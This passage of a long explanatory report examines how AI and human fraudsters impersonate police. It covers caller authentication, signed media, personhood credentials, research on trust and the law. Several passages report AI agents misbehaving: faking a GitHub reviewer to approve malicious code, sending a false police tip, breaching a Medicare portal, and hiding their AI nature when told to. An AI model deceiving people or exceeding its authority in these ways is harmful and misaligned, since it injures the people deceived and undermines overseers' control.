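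An accurate A rating shows that the caller has the right to use the number, but not who the caller works for. A fraudster who rents a telephone number has the right to use it and can get an accurate A rating. The rating is more informative when the recipient already knows that the displayed number belongs to the police station. It is then good evidence that the call came through the station's telephone account, though not that the speaker is an officer.

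The United States has required large telephone companies to sign calls carried over internet-based networks since 2021, and Canada and France have similar rules. But older equipment can drop the signature, and many calls from abroad arrive without one, so an unsigned call may be genuine. *CallShield* (2026) explores authenticating the caller over the call's audio channel instead.

### Signed media and watermarks

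Publishers can also sign pictures, sound and video. Under C2PA, a standard backed by companies including Adobe and Microsoft, a camera or editing program attaches a signed record to a file. The record describes how the file was made or changed and includes a digital fingerprint of its contents. If someone alters the file later, its contents no longer match the fingerprint.

A valid record shows who signed the file and that its contents have not changed since. It does not show that the scene was real, since a camera can take a genuine photograph of a fake police badge. A device can also sign an image that does not qualify. In September 2025 Nikon revoked its certificates after a photographer found a way to make one of its cameras do this.

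A missing signature is only weak evidence that a file is fake when few people sign their files. Suppose the FBI signed 5% of its genuine videos and impostors could sign none of theirs. A missing signature would multiply the odds that a video was fake by 1 ÷ 0.95, or about 1.05. If the FBI signed 99% of its videos, a missing signature would multiply the odds by 100. Signing could protect the public from false FBI videos if the bureau signed nearly everything and viewers' apps showed whether each video had a valid signature. Many websites currently remove the signature when a user uploads a file, and screenshots don't preserve it.

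A watermark is a faint pattern that a generator hides in its output. Google's generators, for example, add one called SynthID to images, audio and video. Finding a watermark is strong evidence that the generator made at least part of the file, but its absence proves very little, because the fraudster may have used a generator that doesn't add one, or damaged the pattern by compressing or re-recording the file. Neither watermarks nor C2PA would expose a human fraudster on the telephone.

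### Proving that someone is a person

Websites cannot call back every new user, and software may soon pass any online test that a person can. *Personhood Credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) proposes a credential that proves its holder is a real person without revealing which one. The scheme relies on AI systems being unable to pass for a person face to face or break modern cryptography.

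A person would first show an issuer, perhaps by visiting a government office, that they are human and do not already have one of its credentials. The issuer would then sign a cryptographic key on the person's phone. When a website requested proof, the phone would show that it held a valid credential without revealing whose it was. The website would receive a pseudonym that stayed the same on every visit but differed from the person's pseudonyms on other sites, so it could ban an abusive user without learning their name.

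Personhood credentials could have hindered the AI agent that invented a second GitHub user to approve its malicious code, because it would have needed a separate credential for each person it posed as. But they would not stop most fraudsters who pretend to be police, because those fraudsters are people and could get a credential.

Critics worry that personhood credentials would destroy privacy. Websites that now accept anonymous visitors might start to require a credential, and an issuer would know who had enrolled even if it could not track them online. Adler and colleagues reply that well-designed cryptography stops issuers and websites, even working together, from linking a person's activities. But people without a credential might still lose access to anonymous speech.

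People without identity papers, a suitable phone or the ability to travel to an office could also be locked out of ordinary services. Several issuers with different requirements would help, and would prevent any one issuer from controlling who counts as a person online. But someone who used five issuers might get five credentials, so a website that accepted all five would have a weaker limit on false accounts.

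Thieves could also steal credentials, and people could rent theirs out. Issuers can reduce this by making credentials expire and asking holders to verify themselves again. The one-per-person limit also helps, because a stolen credential gives a thief only one pseudonym on each website. Someone who wanted a thousand fake users on a website would need credentials from a thousand people.

The best-known existing scheme is World, co-founded by OpenAI's Sam Altman, which scans people's irises and issues a digital proof that they are unique humans. In 2024, Spain's data protection authority ordered it to stop collecting scans in the country. The European Union requires member states to offer a digital identity wallet by the end of 2026. A wallet can prove facts such as a person's age or name, so it is broader than a personhood credential. People don't normally use either scheme when they answer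 the phone.

### Identifiers for AI agents

Websites could ask AI agents to identify themselves instead of asking people to prove they are human. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes giving an identifier to each running copy of a system, down to a single chat session. The paper compares this to aviation, where an investigator can look up a particular Boeing 747 as well as facts about all 747s. An identifier could lead to the agent's developer, safety tests and any past incidents, and to someone who can shut the agent down.

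For example, if Claude had attached a signed identifier to the false tip to the Philadelphia police, and the tip form had checked for one, the police could have learned the same day, instead of months later, that an AI agent had written the message.

An identifier shows where an agent comes from, but not whether it is telling the truth or whether its user had the right to give it the task. Someone who steals a company's signing key could make another program look like that company's agent. Developers can replace stolen keys quickly, but only after they notice the theft. An agent posing as a person can also leave the identifier out, so the scheme works best on websites that refuse unidentified software and have another way to recognise it.

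Refusing agents that have no recognised issuer could shut out hobbyists and small developers. Open registration would reduce this harm, but it would also let dishonest developers register. A permanent identifier would also reduce privacy, because websites could use it to follow a user's errands from one site to another. A new identifier for each session would make this tracking harder, if the developer kept the link to the user private and disclosed it only for a proper investigation.

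OpenAI's ChatGPT agent, launched in 2025, already signs its requests to websites, so a website can check that they came from OpenAI. The signatures carry much less information than Chan and colleagues propose, and they do not apply to telephone calls.

### A detective who knows the case number

Suppose a woman reported a burglary last month. A man now calls, says he is Detective Harris, and gives the correct case number. He tells her that the burglars have her bank details and that she must move her savings today.

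Det. David Coffey of the Toronto police told CityNews in *‘It’s very effective’* (2026) that fraudsters may know a person's name, their bank and the last four digits of their card. He attributed this to AI, but a stolen customer list would provide the same details. Toronto police had received about 17,000 fraud reports by late October 2026, and one in six concerned impersonation.

The table shows what the woman could learn from each check if the caller were a human fraudster.

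| Check | Likely result | What it tells her |
|---|---|---|
| Voice detector | No alarm | The voice is probably human |
| Case number | Correct | The caller has seen or heard the number |
| Signed caller ID | "Verified" | The caller may use that telephone number |
| Personhood credential | Valid | The caller has a credential issued to a person |
| Calling the station | No record of the call | The police probably did not send him |

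People who have reported a crime cannot safely assume that every call from someone claiming to be a detective is fake. The FBI's complaint centre, for example, never rings people who file reports, but agents from a local FBI office or other police may. They should hang up, find the station's number themselves and ask whether a detective on their case rang that day. If the person on the desk does not know, they can ask for the officer in charge to arrange a time to speak, or visit the station.

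Coffey advises people to treat urgency as a reason to slow down and not to rely on callers to verify their own identity. If a caller who claims to be a detective offers to transfer them to his supervisor, they will only be speaking to someone he chose. A real detective may be annoyed by the delay, but he can wait ten minutes while they ring the station.

If the station confirms that he is genuine, she still has no reason to move her savings on his instructions. She can ring her bank on the number printed on her card and ask whether the account is at risk. The same steps would work if the caller were a machine, including one that the police had authorised.

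## Arguments and studies on the harm to trust

Some philosophers and lawyers think that impersonation does its greatest damage by making people doubt what is real. For example, a woman who rings the police station to check on a genuine detective loses ten minutes and keeps him waiting, though neither of them has dealt with a fraudster. The argument is plausible, but experiments support only parts of it.

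### How cheap imitation hurts genuine officers

A signal is something people treat as evidence of a fact they cannot observe. A police uniform signals that the wearer is an officer. People can rely on it because few impostors wear one. Uniforms are cheap, but an impostor in uniform has to appear in person and risk arrest. An official-sounding voice on the telephone is a weaker signal because the caller may be abroad, out of reach of the police.

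Let p be the chance that an attempted fraud succeeds, G the gain if it does, and c the cost of the attempt, including the risk of punishment. The fraud pays when

p × G > c.

Suppose a successful fake police call brings in $5,000. Each call costs the fraudster $10 in wages if a person makes it and 10 cents if software does. The table shows the average profit per call for three scripts, one good and two poor.

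| People the script fools | Average takings per call | Profit with a human caller | Profit with software |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | $50.00 | $40.00 | $49.90 |
| 1 in 1,000 | $5.00 | −$5.00 | $4.90 |
| 1 in 10,000 | $0.50 | −$9.50 | $0.40 |

Software adds little to the profit from a good script, but it makes the two poor scripts worth using. The human caller must fool more than one person in 500 to make money, while the software needs to fool only one in 50,000.

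Suppose that the police in a town make 1,000 genuine calls a month and fraudsters make 10. About 99% of the calls from supposed officers are genuine. If software lets the fraudsters make 9,000 calls with the worst script, that share falls to 10%. Those 9,000 calls would defraud fewer than one person a month on average, but they would give everyone in the town good reason to doubt a real officer. If residents took ten minutes to check each of the 1,000 genuine calls, the checks would take about 167 hours a month.

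Suspicion also protects people, because it lowers p. But fraudsters can profit from calling until p falls to c ÷ G, which is lower when calls are cheaper. A town could therefore have few victims and still have residents who hang up on real detectives.

These numbers are invented, and the argument has two weaknesses. Telephones made it easy to pose as an officer long before AI, and the Noida call centres made money with human callers, so AI may make less difference than in the example. The argument also depends on people having nothing but the voice to go on. If they ring the station to check, its confirmation is still hard to fake, and a genuine officer is only delayed.

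### Counterfeit people

In a May 2023 essay for *The Atlantic*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett compared machines that pass for people to counterfeit money. He wrote that societies have treated counterfeiting as a very serious crime because it undermines the trust they depend on. He thought "counterfeit people" were worse, since they could destroy human freedom as well as economies. According to extracts in *Dennett on AI*, a post on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, he expected enormous damage to trust even if people learned reliable ways to expose the fakes.

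*Do Counterfeit Digital People Threaten the Cognitive Elite?*, an essay on the blog Philosophical Disquisitions, reconstructs Dennett's argument. People tend to treat anything that behaves like a person as though it had beliefs and desires, which Dennett called taking the intentional stance. Counterfeit people exploit that habit. Once they are common, nobody can assume that a stranger online is human, so everyone has to keep checking. The companies and governments that control the technology can use it to manipulate the public. Some people may get so tired of telling real from fake that they stop paying attention, and Dennett thought democracy could not survive that, because it needs citizens who give informed consent.

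He wanted governments to outlaw making counterfeit people and "passing along" copies of them. He proposed a watermark like the EURion constellation, a pattern that protects most of the world's currencies. Phones and computers would be built to show a warning when they detected the watermark, and anyone who disabled it would face severe penalties. Three years later, the AI critic Gary Marcus renewed the call in *We URGENTLY need a federal law forbidding AI from impersonating humans*, arguing that anyone's appearance can now be faked for almost nothing.

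Schliesser (2023), in *Counterfeit digital persons*, called Dennett's essay alarmist. According to Philosophical Disquisitions, one of Schliesser's objections is that democracy depends on the consent of the governed, who need not be well informed. If he is right, the essay exaggerates the threat to democracy, but people at home still have reason to worry about fake police calls.

Some readers of Daily Nous accused Dennett of inconsistency. He had long argued that a system has beliefs if it is useful to treat it as having them, so they asked how he could call a convincing machine a counterfeit person. Others replied that having beliefs does not make something a person. The dispute has little bearing on police impersonation, because a fraudster's claim to be an officer is false even when the fraudster is human.

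The history of coins makes the comparison with money more helpful. Philosophical Disquisitions credits Tim Worstall, a commenter on Schliesser's article, with distinguishing two kinds of forgery. Some forgers used cheap metal, which made people suspicious of every coin. Others struck coins without the ruler's permission, which threatened the ruler's power even if the metal was good. A machine that passes for human resembles the coin made of cheap metal, while a false police officer is more like the unauthorised coin, because he may say exactly what a real officer would say and lack only the authority to speak for the police. Dennett's ban would not cover a human impostor, or a robot that admitted to being a machine but falsely claimed that the police had sent it.

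### The British rule on deceptive robots

A group in Britain proposed a milder rule 13 years before Dennett's essay. In September 2010, two of the country's research councils, which fund research in engineering and the arts, brought together specialists in technology, law, the arts and social science. The specialists drew up five principles for people who design, sell and use robots. Boden, Bryson and colleagues (2016) later published the principles in a journal paper, *Principles of Robotics*.

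The fourth principle says that robots "should not be designed in a deceptive way to exploit vulnerable users" and that their machine nature should be transparent. The drafters were thinking of robot toys that comfort people who can't keep a pet. A manufacturer could tell an owner who had grown attached to such a toy that it had needs, then charge for meeting them. The principle does not forbid all deception, since the drafters accepted that a robot may, and sometimes should, give an impression of real intelligence, as long as anyone who deals with it can find out what it is. They compared finding out to lifting the curtain in *The Wizard of Oz*.

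Bryson (2016), in *The meaning of the EPSRC principles of robotics*, recalls that the academics at the meeting had all seen how eagerly people identify with machines. They agreed that the greatest moral hazard was that companies and governments might exploit this, for example by presenting a robot as responsible for human lives. Collins (2017), in *Vulnerable users*, questions whether the resulting rule is valid, including whether it correctly describes what robots are.

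Boden and colleagues say the fourth principle was the hardest to word. Its reference to vulnerable users fits police impersonation badly, because fraudsters who pose as officers can also deceive people outside any group usually called vulnerable. The Miami student who received the jury-duty call was, as far as anyone has reported, a healthy adult. The drafters' practical suggestions would help more. They asked whether robots should carry visible barcodes, and proposed a public register of who is responsible for each robot, like the one for cars. A householder could then check whether a robot with police markings belonged to the police.

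### The liar's dividend

Fakes can also help people who deny the truth, a benefit that the law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron named the liar's dividend. Chesney and Citron (2019) argue in *Deep Fakes* that as the public learns that anyone can fake a recording, a guilty person can more easily dismiss a genuine one. The dividend therefore grows as campaigns succeed in warning people about deepfakes. Chesney and Citron also expected journalists to become slower to report real events, for fear that the evidence would turn out to be false.

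The police can benefit from this dividend too. In 2017 Spain's foreign minister, Alfonso Dastis, responded to pictures of police violence in Catalonia by saying he had seen fake photos. When the Osceola sheriff said AI had produced the voicemail from "Captain Moser", he was defending an officer against an impostor. But an officer who had really left a threatening message could give the same explanation, and the recipient might struggle to disprove it.

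*The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) tested whether such denials work. The study consisted of five online experiments with 15,287 American adults between February 2021 and November 2022. Each participant learned of a real scandal in which one of four politicians, two from each party, had said something insensitive or embarrassing. Some read a transcript, and in two of the experiments others watched the video.

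The researchers then showed some participants an invented reply from the politician. In one version, the politician claimed that the story was false and that it is hard to know what to believe these days. In another, the politician claimed it was false and blamed opponents. A comparison group saw no reply. All the participants then said how willing they were to support, defend, vote for and donate to the politician.

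The next table shows the change in support, compared with silence, in the two experiments that used both text and video. The changes are in standard deviations, a measure of how much people's answers vary. Political psychologists commonly call an effect of 0.1 small and 0.2 medium.

| Reply | Text, 2021 | Text, 2022 | Video, 2021 | Video, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "It is hard to know what is true" | +0.19 | +0.24 | No clear effect | No clear effect |
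| "My opponents are behind this" | +0.15 | +0.21 | No clear effect | +0.14 |

In the 2021 experiment, 44% of those who read the transcript and saw no reply said they would not support the politician, compared with 32% to 34% of those who saw either denial. Supporters of the politician's party, independents and supporters of the other party all became more favourable.

The results for video are surprising, because Chesney and Citron were worried mainly about deepfakes. Most people seem to have trusted what they saw. They may trust video less now, since the last of these experiments took place before video generators became widely available. The one denial that worked against video came in the later of the two experiments, which may be a sign of growing doubt, but the researchers also point out that this experiment followed an election, when people were more inclined to side with their own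 party. The denials were also worded differently, since the politician called the video a deepfake but said only that the text story was untrue.

Another result casts doubt on whether AI contributes much to the liar's dividend. In one experiment, Schiff and colleagues compared the claim that a story was false news with a plain denial and with an apology. Claiming false news won 0.10 standard deviations more support than apologising, but it did not do reliably better than a plain denial, which politicians could use before anyone had heard of deepfakes. Plain denials may have become more believable because people now know about fakes, but the experiment could not test that.

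It is also unclear whether participants believed the politicians. In the first experiments, the denials had no clear effect on belief in the scandal. The researchers later asked more precisely whether the politician "really said" the words, and 44% of the comparison group agreed, against 35% or 36% of those who saw a denial. Some people may have backed the politician for fighting the press while still believing the story.

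In the experiments, the researchers did not find the wider damage they had expected. Reading a false denial did not lower trust in the media compared with reading no reply. Trust was lower after a false denial than after an apology, but the apology may have raised trust by confirming that the journalists were right. A single denial is also a weak test of what years of denials might do, and only 23% to 33% of the comparison groups trusted the media to begin with.

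### Doubt about genuine recordings

*Deepfakes and Disinformation* (2020), by Cristian Vaccari and Andrew Chadwick, which Schiff and colleagues cite, examines more directly how deepfakes affect trust. Vaccari and Chadwick showed people in the UK versions of a deepfake of Barack Obama. The deceptive versions did not mislead more viewers than a version that revealed the trick, but they left more viewers unsure what to believe. Those who were unsure also reported less trust in news on social media. This is weaker evidence than a direct fall in trust would be, because people who already distrusted such news may have been more likely to feel unsure.

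John Ternovski, Joshua Kalla and Peter Aronow tested warnings about deepfakes in *The Negative Consequences of Informing Voters about Deepfakes* (2022). People who read a general warning became no better at spotting manipulated videos, but they became more likely to call any video fake, including real ones.

That is a problem for police forces that warn the public about false officers. A general warning to be careful may only make residents suspicious of everyone, including real detectives. Advice to hang up and ring the station gives them a way to tell real officers from false ones. The experiment did not test such advice, so its result does not show that every warning backfires.

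### Worry and changed behaviour

In a 2019 survey that Schiff and colleagues cite, 89% of Americans said they came across made-up news at least sometimes, and 90% said that altered images and video cause confusion. *RealityTest*'s 2026 survey found that most people in its UK sample had at some point been unsure whether they were dealing with a human or an AI. These figures don't measure confidence in calls from the police, and someone who says deepfakes are confusing may still answer the phone and do as the caller says.

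The politicians' scandals illustrate the gap between attitudes and actions. False denials made people more willing to say they would support, defend or vote for the politician, but had less effect on whether they said they would donate. Even the answers about donating were only statements of intent, because nobody asked the participants for money.

Behaviour has changed most clearly among companies that receive data requests. Kodex's second round of checks, for example, can delay genuine officers as well as impostors. This is good evidence that impersonation hinders genuine police, but most of it concerns hijacked email accounts and does not involve AI.

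A police force could easily measure the public's behaviour by recording how many people return a genuine detective's voicemail, how many hang up on him, and how many ring the front desk to check. If the Osceola sheriff's office had kept such figures before its warning in October 2026, it could now see whether residents had started checking calls or stopped answering them.

### Reasons to doubt the alarm

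In *Misinformation Reloaded?* (2023), Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier argued that fears about generative AI and misinformation were overblown. False stories were already easy to produce, so making them easier to produce need not mean that more people read them. Demand limits their spread, and most people get most of their news from established outlets. Better fakes also add little when a crude one, or a real photograph with a false caption, already satisfies the people who want to believe it. Studies that Schiff and colleagues review support this view, finding that false news makes up a small part of what people read and that a single false message may not be very persuasive.

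Part of this argument applies to police impersonators, who could frighten people long before voice cloning existed. But demand does not limit fraudulent calls, because the caller chooses the victim. Voters can also compare a false story with other news for weeks before an election, while a caller posing as a detective tries to keep his victim on the line until she pays.

People may also adapt. In the first of the politician experiments, 22% of participants had not heard of deepfakes, and less than two years later the figure was 8%. Dennett's comparison with counterfeit money supports some optimism, since forgers have not stopped people from using cash. But banknotes became harder to forge because their issuers added security features that anyone can check. People cannot check a telephone call in this way unless the police and telephone companies provide similar features.

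### Deception that may be harmless or useful

Dennett's critics also point out that people make imitations for good reasons. Academics and pop stars have created digital copies of themselves, and Philosophical Disquisitions suggests that humanlike software could tutor people or help them work. One project trained a chatbot on Dennett's writings, and experts on his work sometimes mistook its answers for his. Chesney and Citron oppose a complete ban on deepfakes for similar reasons. They argue that a ban would cover routine improvements to sound and pictures, discourage experiments in art, history and teaching, and let politicians threaten people who parody them.

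Babel and colleagues go further and defend some machines that claim to have feelings. They suggest that a machine might tell someone about to jump from a ledge, "I will miss you if you die", while human help is on the way. They also consider a machine that tells a chemotherapy patient it will be upset if they do not take their medicine. Milder cases include an exercise coach that says it believes in its user, and a reading program that tells a child how much it learns from being read to. Someone would eventually have to explain to the child that the program is not a person.

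In all these cases, they want the user or a guardian to agree beforehand, after a conversation about what the machine may say and what could go wrong. This is hard to arrange with a stranger who is threatening to jump from a ledge. But the condition separates their examples from police impersonation, because nobody would agree to let a fake detective scare them into handing over their savings. A patient can agree to let a machine nag her with fake feelings, and the nagging may still work months later.

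### Police officers who pose as other people

Police use of AI personas is a difficult case for a ban on counterfeit people. In 2025, 404 Media's *This ‘College Protester’ Isn’t Real. It’s an AI-Powered Undercover Bot for Cops*, produced with support from *WIRED*, reported that American police departments near the Mexican border were paying hundreds of thousands of dollars for AI-generated online personas. The product, Overwatch, is made by the New York company Massive Blue. Its personas gather intelligence by talking to suspected drug and human traffickers, but also to "college protesters" and "radicalized" activists.

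An Overwatch persona hides its real connection to the police, whereas a false officer claims police authority that he lacks. People may obey a false officer because they fear arrest, but those who talk to a persona have no duty to do what it asks. Dennett's ban would cover the persona because it passes for a person, even though it does not impersonate an official.

There is a reasonable case for letting police use such software against traffickers, since detectives already pose as children or buyers online and a program could take over hours of distressing conversation. It is less clear whether the software works. *Police Use AI Bots to Pose as Trafficking Victims Online*, an anonymous summary of the reporting, says that Pinal County in Arizona had a $360,000 contract and that no arrests had yet followed.

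The persona aimed at protesters is harder to justify. According to *Overwatch AI Personas Go Undercover for Cops Online*, an article on the opinion site Liberty Nation, the persona poses as a lonely, childless divorcee who likes baking and activism. The article adds that the documents did not explain how Massive Blue decides who is a potential suspect.

A human undercover officer can befriend only a few people at a time, so a police force has to choose targets who seem worth the effort. As with fraud, software makes it practical to approach many more people, so police can contact hundreds who have probably done nothing wrong. Strangers who receive messages from real protesters then have reason to wonder whether the senders are genuine, as do people contacted by real detectives.

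A complete ban would stop police from using personas against traffickers, while a general exemption would let police use them against protesters. A better rule would permit a persona only against a named suspect, with a judge's approval and a full record of the conversation. This would restore some of the restraint that the cost of human officers used to provide.

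## What the law forbids and whom it holds responsible

Most of what a false officer does is already illegal, whether a person or a machine is speaking. Separate laws forbid claiming an office one does not hold, breaking into a computer, deceiving customers and, in some places, hiding that a caller is a machine. These laws fit a fraudster who uses a voice clone much better than an AI agent that poses as an officer without being told to, because most of the criminal offences require that somebody intended the deception.

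### Claiming an office

Section 912 of title 18 of the US Code makes it a federal offence to pretend to be a federal officer or employee and then either act as one or use the pretence to demand or obtain "any money, paper, document, or thing of value". The maximum sentence is three years. The wording is the same in Justia's *Officer or employee of the United States* (2020) and Counsel Stack's *Officer or employee of the United States*, a copy updated during the Congress of 2025 and 2026.

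A demand is enough, so a caller who claims to be from the FBI and asks for a file commits the offence even if the clerk refuses. The demand need not be for money. In *United States v. Sheker* (1980), a federal appeals court decided that information about a person's whereabouts could be a thing of value.

The role of intent is less settled. An earlier version of the offence required an "intent to defraud". The Supreme Court read those words broadly in *United States v. Lepowitch* (1943), holding that it was enough for the impostor to try, by deceit, to make someone do what they would not otherwise have done. Congress dropped the words when it revised the criminal code in 1948, and appeals courts have since disagreed about whether prosecutors must still prove such an intent. Both views still require somebody to pretend, which is rarely accidental.

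Section 912 covers only federal office, so posing as a city police officer falls under state law. New York, for example, punishes anyone who pretends to be a public servant to make someone submit to the pretended authority or act in reliance on it.

The offence in England and Wales is broader and does not require the offender to ask for anything. *Impersonation, etc* (2012), a dated official copy of section 90 of the Police Act 1996, covers anyone who impersonates a police officer "with intent to deceive", or who says or does anything "calculated falsely to suggest" that he is one. The maximum penalty is six months in prison and a fine. Wearing a police uniform in a way "calculated to deceive" is a lesser offence, punishable only by a fine. English courts have read that phrase as "likely to deceive", so a prosecutor need not prove what the wearer intended. The *Police Act 1996* was still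 in force in August 2026.

Section 90 concerns what a person suggests about himself. If a man's software says "I am Officer Lee", he is arguably making that claim through it. The section fits less easily if he sends a robot to say "the police sent me", because he is presenting neither himself nor the robot as a constable. Fraud law would cover him if he was after money or property.

The section also does not cover an officer who abuses a genuine position. The policeman who abducted Sarah Everard in London in 2021, and later murdered her, detained her using his warrant card, the identity card British officers carry. The card was valid because he was a serving officer, as Parpworth (2021) points out in *Impersonating a police officer*, so he would have passed any identity check.

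American prosecutors seldom use section 912. TRAC's *Officer or employee of the United States*, a page of federal court statistics, lists 21 prosecutions and 16 convictions in the first nine months of the 2026 fiscal year. The FBI received 32,424 complaints of government impersonation in 2025, though many of the impostors were probably abroad. Prosecutors can also charge a false officer with wire fraud, as they did with Ceraolo over the Bangladeshi emails, so the number of section 912 cases understates how often they pursue impostors.

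### Entering the files

The main US law on computer break-ins, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, punishes anyone who obtains information by intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation or exceeding the access they have. It easily covers Singh's use of another man's password, but may not cover a corrupt officer who uses his own. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court overturned the conviction of a Georgia police sergeant who had searched a number-plate database in exchange for money, because he had the right to use that database even though he had broken his department's rules.

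Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 applies when someone makes a computer do something in order to access a program or data, knowing that they have no authority to do so. That knowledge can be missing when the intruder is an AI agent. A developer who wrongly believes that a test network has no internet connection does not know that the agent is entering a stranger's server. The agent may have noted that the server looks real, but the state cannot prosecute an agent. Zweifel-Keegan therefore argues in *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem* that US consumer protection law covers the acts of a company's autonomous agents, while criminal hacking law may not.

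### Deceiving people in trade

The FTC's impersonation rule, in force since April 2024, forbids anyone in commerce from falsely posing as a government body or officer. It covers local police as well as federal agencies, and the FTC does not have to prove that anyone meant to deceive. To obtain civil penalties, though, it must show that the company knew, or had good reason to know, that the rule forbade its conduct.

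The FTC has brought a dozen cases under the rule and won more than $70 million for consumers, according to Digital Watch's *US FTC reveals record losses from imposter scams in 2025*. That is less than a tenth of the $920 million that people reported losing to government impostors in 2025 alone. *Wiley Consumer Protection Download (October 27, 2026)*, a law firm's newsletter, describes two recent cases against ordinary companies rather than telephone gangs. One ended in a default judgment against seven debt relief companies that the FTC had accused of claiming to be from banks, card companies or the federal government. The other is a suit against two passport services companies whose advertisements allegedly made customers think they were dealing with the government. The newsletter's summaries do not mention AI. A court can freeze an American company's accounts but can do much less about a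 call centre overseas.

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephone companies, ruled in February 2024 that an AI-generated voice counts as an "artificial" voice under a 1991 law on unwanted calls. Callers therefore generally need consent before they use one to ring a home or mobile phone, and a person who receives an illegal call can sue for at least $500. The law applies no matter whom the voice claims to be, so the Osceola callers would have broken it just by using a deputy's cloned voice. The ruling now carries less weight because the Supreme Court decided in 2025 that trial courts need not follow the FCC's reading of the law.

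In the best-known case, the FCC fined Steve Kramer, the political consultant behind the false Biden calls in New Hampshire, $6 million for faking the caller ID. But a jury there acquitted him in 2025 of voter suppression and of impersonating a candidate.

### Hiding the machine

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies to design AI systems that talk to people so that those people learn they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. Anyone who uses AI to make a deepfake must say that it is artificial, with some exceptions. For a large firm, fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. These duties have applied since 2 August 2026. Amendments made that year postponed other parts of the Act and gave makers of existing AI generators until 2 December 2026 to mark their output in a form that software can detect.

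The duty to identify an AI system does not apply to systems that the law authorises for detecting, preventing, investigating or prosecuting crime, as long as there are safeguards for other people's rights. European police could therefore run an undercover persona like Overwatch without disclosing that it is AI, if their national law allowed it. The exemption does not cover systems that the public uses to report crimes, so people who report a burglary to a police chatbot must be told that it is an AI system.

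California's bot law is older and narrower. It forbids using a bot to mislead someone online about its artificial identity to sell them something or influence their vote. The state has since required operators of companion chatbots to tell users that they are talking to AI if a reasonable person might think otherwise. Another law, in force since January 2026, forbids AI systems from suggesting that they hold a health-care licence. Of these laws, it comes closest to a ban on AI posing as police, because it concerns the status a system claims rather than whether it discloses that it is software.

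China's rules on humanlike AI services are aimed mainly at software that acts as a friend or partner. Providers must remind users that they are not talking to a person.

| Law | In force since | Who must disclose | Would it cover an AI agent that phones a records office? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | 2 August 2026 | The system's maker | Yes |
| California bot law | 1 July 2019 | Whoever uses the bot | No, it covers online sales and election messages |
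| California companion chatbot law | 1 January 2026 | The chatbot's operator | Probably not |
| China's rules on humanlike services | 15 July 2026 | The service's provider | Probably not |

A fraudster willing to claim police powers will not announce that he is using AI, but a disclosure duty makes his silence punishable. A regulator has to show only that a machine made the call without disclosing it, which is easier than proving intent. Because Article 50 applies to the maker, an ordinary product rented by a fraudster might also identify itself as AI even if he tells it not to. In 2026, however, the models in *RealityTest* usually did not disclose that they were AI once told to hide it.

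The disclosure duty is less helpful to the person who answers the phone. Real officers don't announce that they are human, so the person can't tell from a caller's silence on the point whether the caller is an AI. An agent that said "I am an AI system calling for Officer Lee" would also satisfy Article 50 even if Officer Lee didn't exist.

### Who answers for "Officer Lee"

Suppose an AI agent phones a records office in New York, says it is Officer Lee of the city police, and gets the clerk to read out a woman's address.

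If a fraudster told the agent to do this, he is guilty, much as if he had played the clerk a recording. He wanted the clerk to rely on the pretence, and it makes no difference that the agent chose the words. His instructions to the agent would be the best evidence against him.

The company that made the agent is harder to hold responsible. In 2024 the FTC took action against Rytr, whose AI writing tool could produce fake customer reviews. Andrew Ferguson, then a commissioner, dissented. According to Zweifel-Keegan, he argued that penalising a developer because other people could misuse a general-purpose tool stretched the FTC's authority and threatened innovation. The agency set the order aside in December 2025, when Ferguson was its chair.

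Suppose a debt collection firm's staff asked its agent for the address and did not say how to get it. The agent learned that the office helps police, so it posed as Officer Lee. The agent lied, but a court cannot fine or imprison it because it is not a legal person. American prosecutors can charge a company with a crime, but they normally rely on the state of mind of a human employee, and here no employee intended to deceive anyone. They would have a better case if the staff had told the agent to do "whatever it takes", or had suspected that it posed as an officer and avoided reading its logs. Courts can treat people who deliberately avoid confirming a fact they strongly suspect as if they knew it.

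It is easier to hold someone responsible under civil law. The FTC's rule does not require intent, and a firm will struggle to deny responsibility for its software. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a passenger complained to a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia that the airline's chatbot had given him wrong information about bereavement fares. The airline suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to pay. The decision does not bind courts in New York, but they could easily apply the same reasoning. California has had a statute on this since January 2026. Under it, a defendant in a civil case who developed, modified or used an AI system cannot argue that the system caused the harm autonomously, but can still argue that nobody could have foreseen the harm.

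In the last version, a developer testing the agent told it to find a record in a fictional town but left a real telephone line connected by mistake. Nobody wanted the woman's address, and the developer did not think any real clerk existed. The false tip to the Philadelphia police is a real case of this kind. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) quotes a government statement that called Anthropic's incidents "unauthorized and fraudulent use of government and other systems". Fraud ordinarily requires an intention to deceive, but Anthropic thinks Claude was only producing example content.

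A perfect record of the agent's reasoning would not settle who is guilty. Courts can convict someone who uses an innocent party to commit a crime, such as a poisoner who has an unsuspecting nurse give the dose. But if the logs showed that the agent knew the clerk was real, the agent would have the guilty mind and its user would be the innocent party. Criminal law has no ready answer to that, because it does not usually combine what one party knew with what another did.

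### What governments did after the 2026 incidents

On 19 June 2026, an OpenAI agent that was researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI had documented the incident by 12 August but did not tell the responsible agency until 10 September, when it emailed an address for public tips. The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days later. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent reached patients' records.

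A parliamentary committee that was already examining AI questioned OpenAI on 6 October. Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, apologised for the breach, according to White in *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach*. According to Reuters' *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*, OpenAI and Anthropic both told parliament they would welcome a legal duty to report such breaches, and acknowledged that disclosure was currently voluntary.

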